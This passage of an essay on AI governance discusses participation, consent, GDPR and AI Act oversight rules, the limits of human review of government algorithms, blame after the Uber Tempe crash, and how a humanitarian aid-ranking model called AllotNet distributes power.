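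More recent technical work still lets people contribute to AI systems without giving them the power to decide. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) builds AI systems from components that different people supply. It suggests that each contributor's model could vote on decisions by the Borda rule, as in Pittsburgh. But the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they say that their work does not put collective governance into practice.

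### The case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that involving more people in more decisions about AI is the wrong aim. Participation takes time and money, so it can end up limited to people who have plenty of both. It can duplicate the work of legislatures, agencies and courts. Participants may also overlook moral problems that none of them has an interest in raising. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

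The Pittsburgh project partly supports the objection about cost. It took a year, and each participant was asked to attend four or five sessions, paid at 10 dollars an hour. Eight of the 23 dropped out. Almost all the participants were white, and most of those who answered a survey had a degree. *The Right to AI* (2025), which favours participation, also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing.

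Himmelreich also claims that AI creates no new need for justification when governments use it within systems that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, reply that AI can change who has power over whom. When American courts began using the COMPAS program, its developer gained influence over whether defendants waited for trial in jail, although nobody had authorised a software company to shape that decision. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that some uses need no new authorisation, because a company that screens job applicants with AI may be using a power to hire that the law already gives it.

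Their reply answers that part of his case but not his worry about cost. Existing institutions can reduce that cost by doing some of the work. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) brought municipal staff together with ombudsmen and civil-society groups to examine a city's public register of its algorithms. An ombudsman hears complaints as part of the job and can review the next system too, whereas a claimant would have to learn how risk scores work and probably take a day off. But such representatives cannot replace everyone, because they may see a pattern across a hundred complaints and still not know what a particular family would give up to avoid a false accusation.

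### Consent, refusal and human review

The woman with the lung nodule has one clear power when the decision is made, which is to refuse the biopsy. Her consent covers the biopsy but not necessarily the software that read her scan, so she may never learn that an AI estimated her risk. A family on benefits is even less able to refuse, because it needs the money and will agree to whatever the agency's form requires. Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated systems often fail a standard of consent because people don't understand them and can't avoid them.

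Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

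The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an agency can argue that a human decided if a caseworker signs every refusal. European data protection authorities say that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

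Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. But Article 14 gives these powers to the official overseeing the system, and a family applying for benefits cannot use them to make the official reconsider the decision.

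These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits (Nowak, 2026, in *AllotNet*). The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the high-risk duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules will start on 2 August 2028. The Act originally placed most diagnostic software in this group. Its bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

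| Rule | Who gains a power | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: human review of fully automated decisions | The affected person | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14: ability to understand, reverse and stop the system | The operator | No, for benefits from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of the AI's role in a decision | The affected person | Doubtful, since it depends on the same list of high-risk systems |

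California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone also puts a human between the system and the person affected, but that human is a manager who works for the employer. Suppose an AI ranks 200 warehouse workers and recommends dismissing the bottom 10. If a manager spends a minute on each name, a human has made the decision, but a worker who was slow because her scanner was broken is no better off unless the manager asks her. A right to be heard before the decision would help her more than the manager's sign-off.

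### When oversight protects the system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. His more serious charge is that the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency criticized for its risk score can point to the caseworker who checks it, without having to justify using the score at all.

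Later evidence broadly supports Green's doubts, including the experiments in which people with the final say often misjudged when to overrule an AI. He is concerned with officials in particular, and a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested people in a situation closer to theirs. In the study, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system about as readily as one designed to be fair.

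Oversight can also make a system look fairer without improving its decisions, a risk that the Amsterdam rental experiment illustrated.

Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before anyone used the system. Affected people would therefore see the evidence while they could still stop the project. Himmelreich's objection would still apply, because somebody has to read the evidence. A city could reserve the full procedure for systems that can take away people's income or liberty.

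Some oversight works, and the conditions for it are fairly clear. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. A well-trained caseworker may still lack suitable intentions if her agency rewards her for closing cases quickly. She may also lack power, because she rarely decides alone. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight* points out that theories of oversight usually assume a single overseer, whereas hierarchical teams often make the decisions in public services. If the caseworker must persuade a supervisor before she can depart from the score but needs no permission to follow it, she will probably follow it more often than she should.

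### Explanations that power requires

A family refused housing or benefits usually wants to know why, and the obvious reason to tell them is that it helps them appeal. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a broader reason, based on his view that anyone who can shape other people's prospects, options or beliefs has power over them. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he counts an agency that uses AI to allocate housing or benefits as exercising power over everyone who might receive them, including those who gain from its decisions.

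Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the right people must hold power over others and use it by proper procedures, even when its results are good. Otherwise it conflicts with individual freedom, equality between citizens and a community's control over its own affairs. When the power is used to govern, reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to find out whether it meets these standards. They can't do that if an AI system is secret or nobody can explain it, so those who govern with AI owe the whole community explanations.

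Explanations therefore have to cover the whole system as well as the individual case. A letter might truthfully tell a family that the agency flagged its claim because of two changes of address in a year. The family could check the addresses, but it could not learn from the letter that the score flags renters three times as often as homeowners, or that a private company chose the threshold. Journalists, voters and members of parliament would need the error rates for different groups, the purpose of the score and the name of whoever approved it.

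Stone and Mittelstadt argue that showing a system is accurate does not answer such questions, because how well somebody uses a power is a separate matter from why that person has it. Estlund made much the same objection about experts and bosses. The objection applies to the companies that supply the software as well as to the software.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a different sense. For him, power is legitimate if the people under it widely believe that it is exercised rightfully. He thinks law should help people form this belief on good grounds. Institutions that the public already recognises should make the rules, officials should give reasons in a familiar form, and anyone affected should be able to get an impartial review.

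Stone and Mittelstadt think the public's belief is at best a rough guide to whether a system is legitimate. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out, and people tend to stop questioning systems they depend on every day. The disagreement matters most for a popular system that nobody has properly authorised. It is legitimate in Abiri's sense as long as people accept it, but Stone and Mittelstadt don't think its popularity settles whether it is legitimate. Abiri's second look is valuable on either view, because it can uncover mistakes that would change people's minds.

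### Appeals that change the rule

Abiri wants appeals to have published deadlines, reviewers with access to the system, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. Correcting the rule can help many more people. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 100 families. If 20 appeal and 15 win, 85 families are still without money they are entitled to. Suppose also that 12 of the 15 were refused because the agency's score counted a change of address as a sign of fraud. If the same error explains 60 of the other 85 refusals, the agency can find those families in its records and pay them too.

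Appeals also put the work on people who have just lost their income. Continuing their payments until the review is over would protect them and give the agency a reason to finish quickly. A second opinion before the biopsy would similarly protect the woman with the nodule, because the procedure could puncture her lung and a later appeal couldn't undo the injury.

### Who takes the blame

Somebody must also answer for the decision, and the nearest human is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human with limited control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

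In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road but was streaming a television show. American investigators found that the software had failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber kept the car's built-in emergency braking off while the computer was driving. They also criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

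Vasquez was at fault, but she had not disabled the brakes or decided that one person could stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed her. Punishing only her would leave those choices in place. Similarly, an agency that disciplines a caseworker for approving a wrong refusal may keep using the score that produced it, which does nothing to help the next family. Affected people need a claim against whoever can fix the cause, which is often the agency or the developer.

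### A queue that may not reject anyone

A proposal for humanitarian aid shows how hard it can be to see who holds power. Nowak built AllotNet, a small model designed to help aid organisations decide which households to help first. Under its main rule, it may queue households for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. He adopted this rule because of scandals such as Australia's Robodebt, in which an automated scheme wrongly demanded money from people on benefits.

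The model scores each household's need on seven ethical criteria. A planning program then predicts what different forms of aid would achieve and recommends those that meet the most need per dollar. Nowak tested it on 400,000 simulated households with a budget of 12 million dollars. It proposed aid for 109,650 of them, including only 384 of the 1,000 with the highest need scores.

| Household | Rank by need | Share of basic needs it cannot afford | Proposed aid |
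|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 82% | 32 dollars a month |
| B | 281 | 97% | None |
| C | 221,544 | 6% | 6 dollars a month |

Household B could afford almost nothing, but its basic needs cost about three and a half times as much as A's, while a small payment covered Household C's whole shortfall. The formula gives no extra credit for helping more people, so it tends to pass over large families. Nowak acknowledges this and says that a real programme might need an explicit rule to correct it.

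Household B would have gone without even though the software rejected nobody. When the money runs out partway down a queue, a low place has the same effect as a refusal, but the household gets no letter to appeal against. The human reviewer is a limited safeguard at this scale. Checking the 109,650 proposals at five minutes each would take one person about five years of full-time work, and those proposals would not include household B.

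| Power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Choose the seven criteria and the planning formula | The designer |
| Supply the judgments behind the weights | Adults who complete an online study |
| Set the budget | Donors and the aid organisation |
| Rank households and propose aid | The software |
| Change the weights or veto a proposal | Staff who review the queue |
| Live with the result | The households |

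The study is meant to gather moral judgments in six languages, which would be a broader base than one programmer's opinion. But it does not recruit vulnerable people, a normal research precaution that probably excludes many of those who depend on aid. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real answers, since the only ones so far came from 12 people testing the website. He is also withholding the names of the criteria until August 2030 so they don't influence future participants. The software will stay unreleased until then too, but Lazar's argument implies that nobody should use it on real households before those households can learn what it scores.

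Some people might never enter the queue. In Togo, a programme that used mobile-phone data to find poor households missed 53 percent of those it was meant to reach in rural areas. Nowak notes that 53 percent of women there own a phone, compared with 79 percent of men. A rule against rejection does not help a woman the system has no record of, so she needs a way to apply in person.

The rule does give households a person they can ask for reasons. To have real power, they would also need to know their place in the queue before the money runs out and be able to appeal to someone outside the aid organisation. Household B could then argue that the formula should count how many people each payment helps. The outside reviewer would need the authority to change the formula, because moving one large family up the queue would not help other large families.
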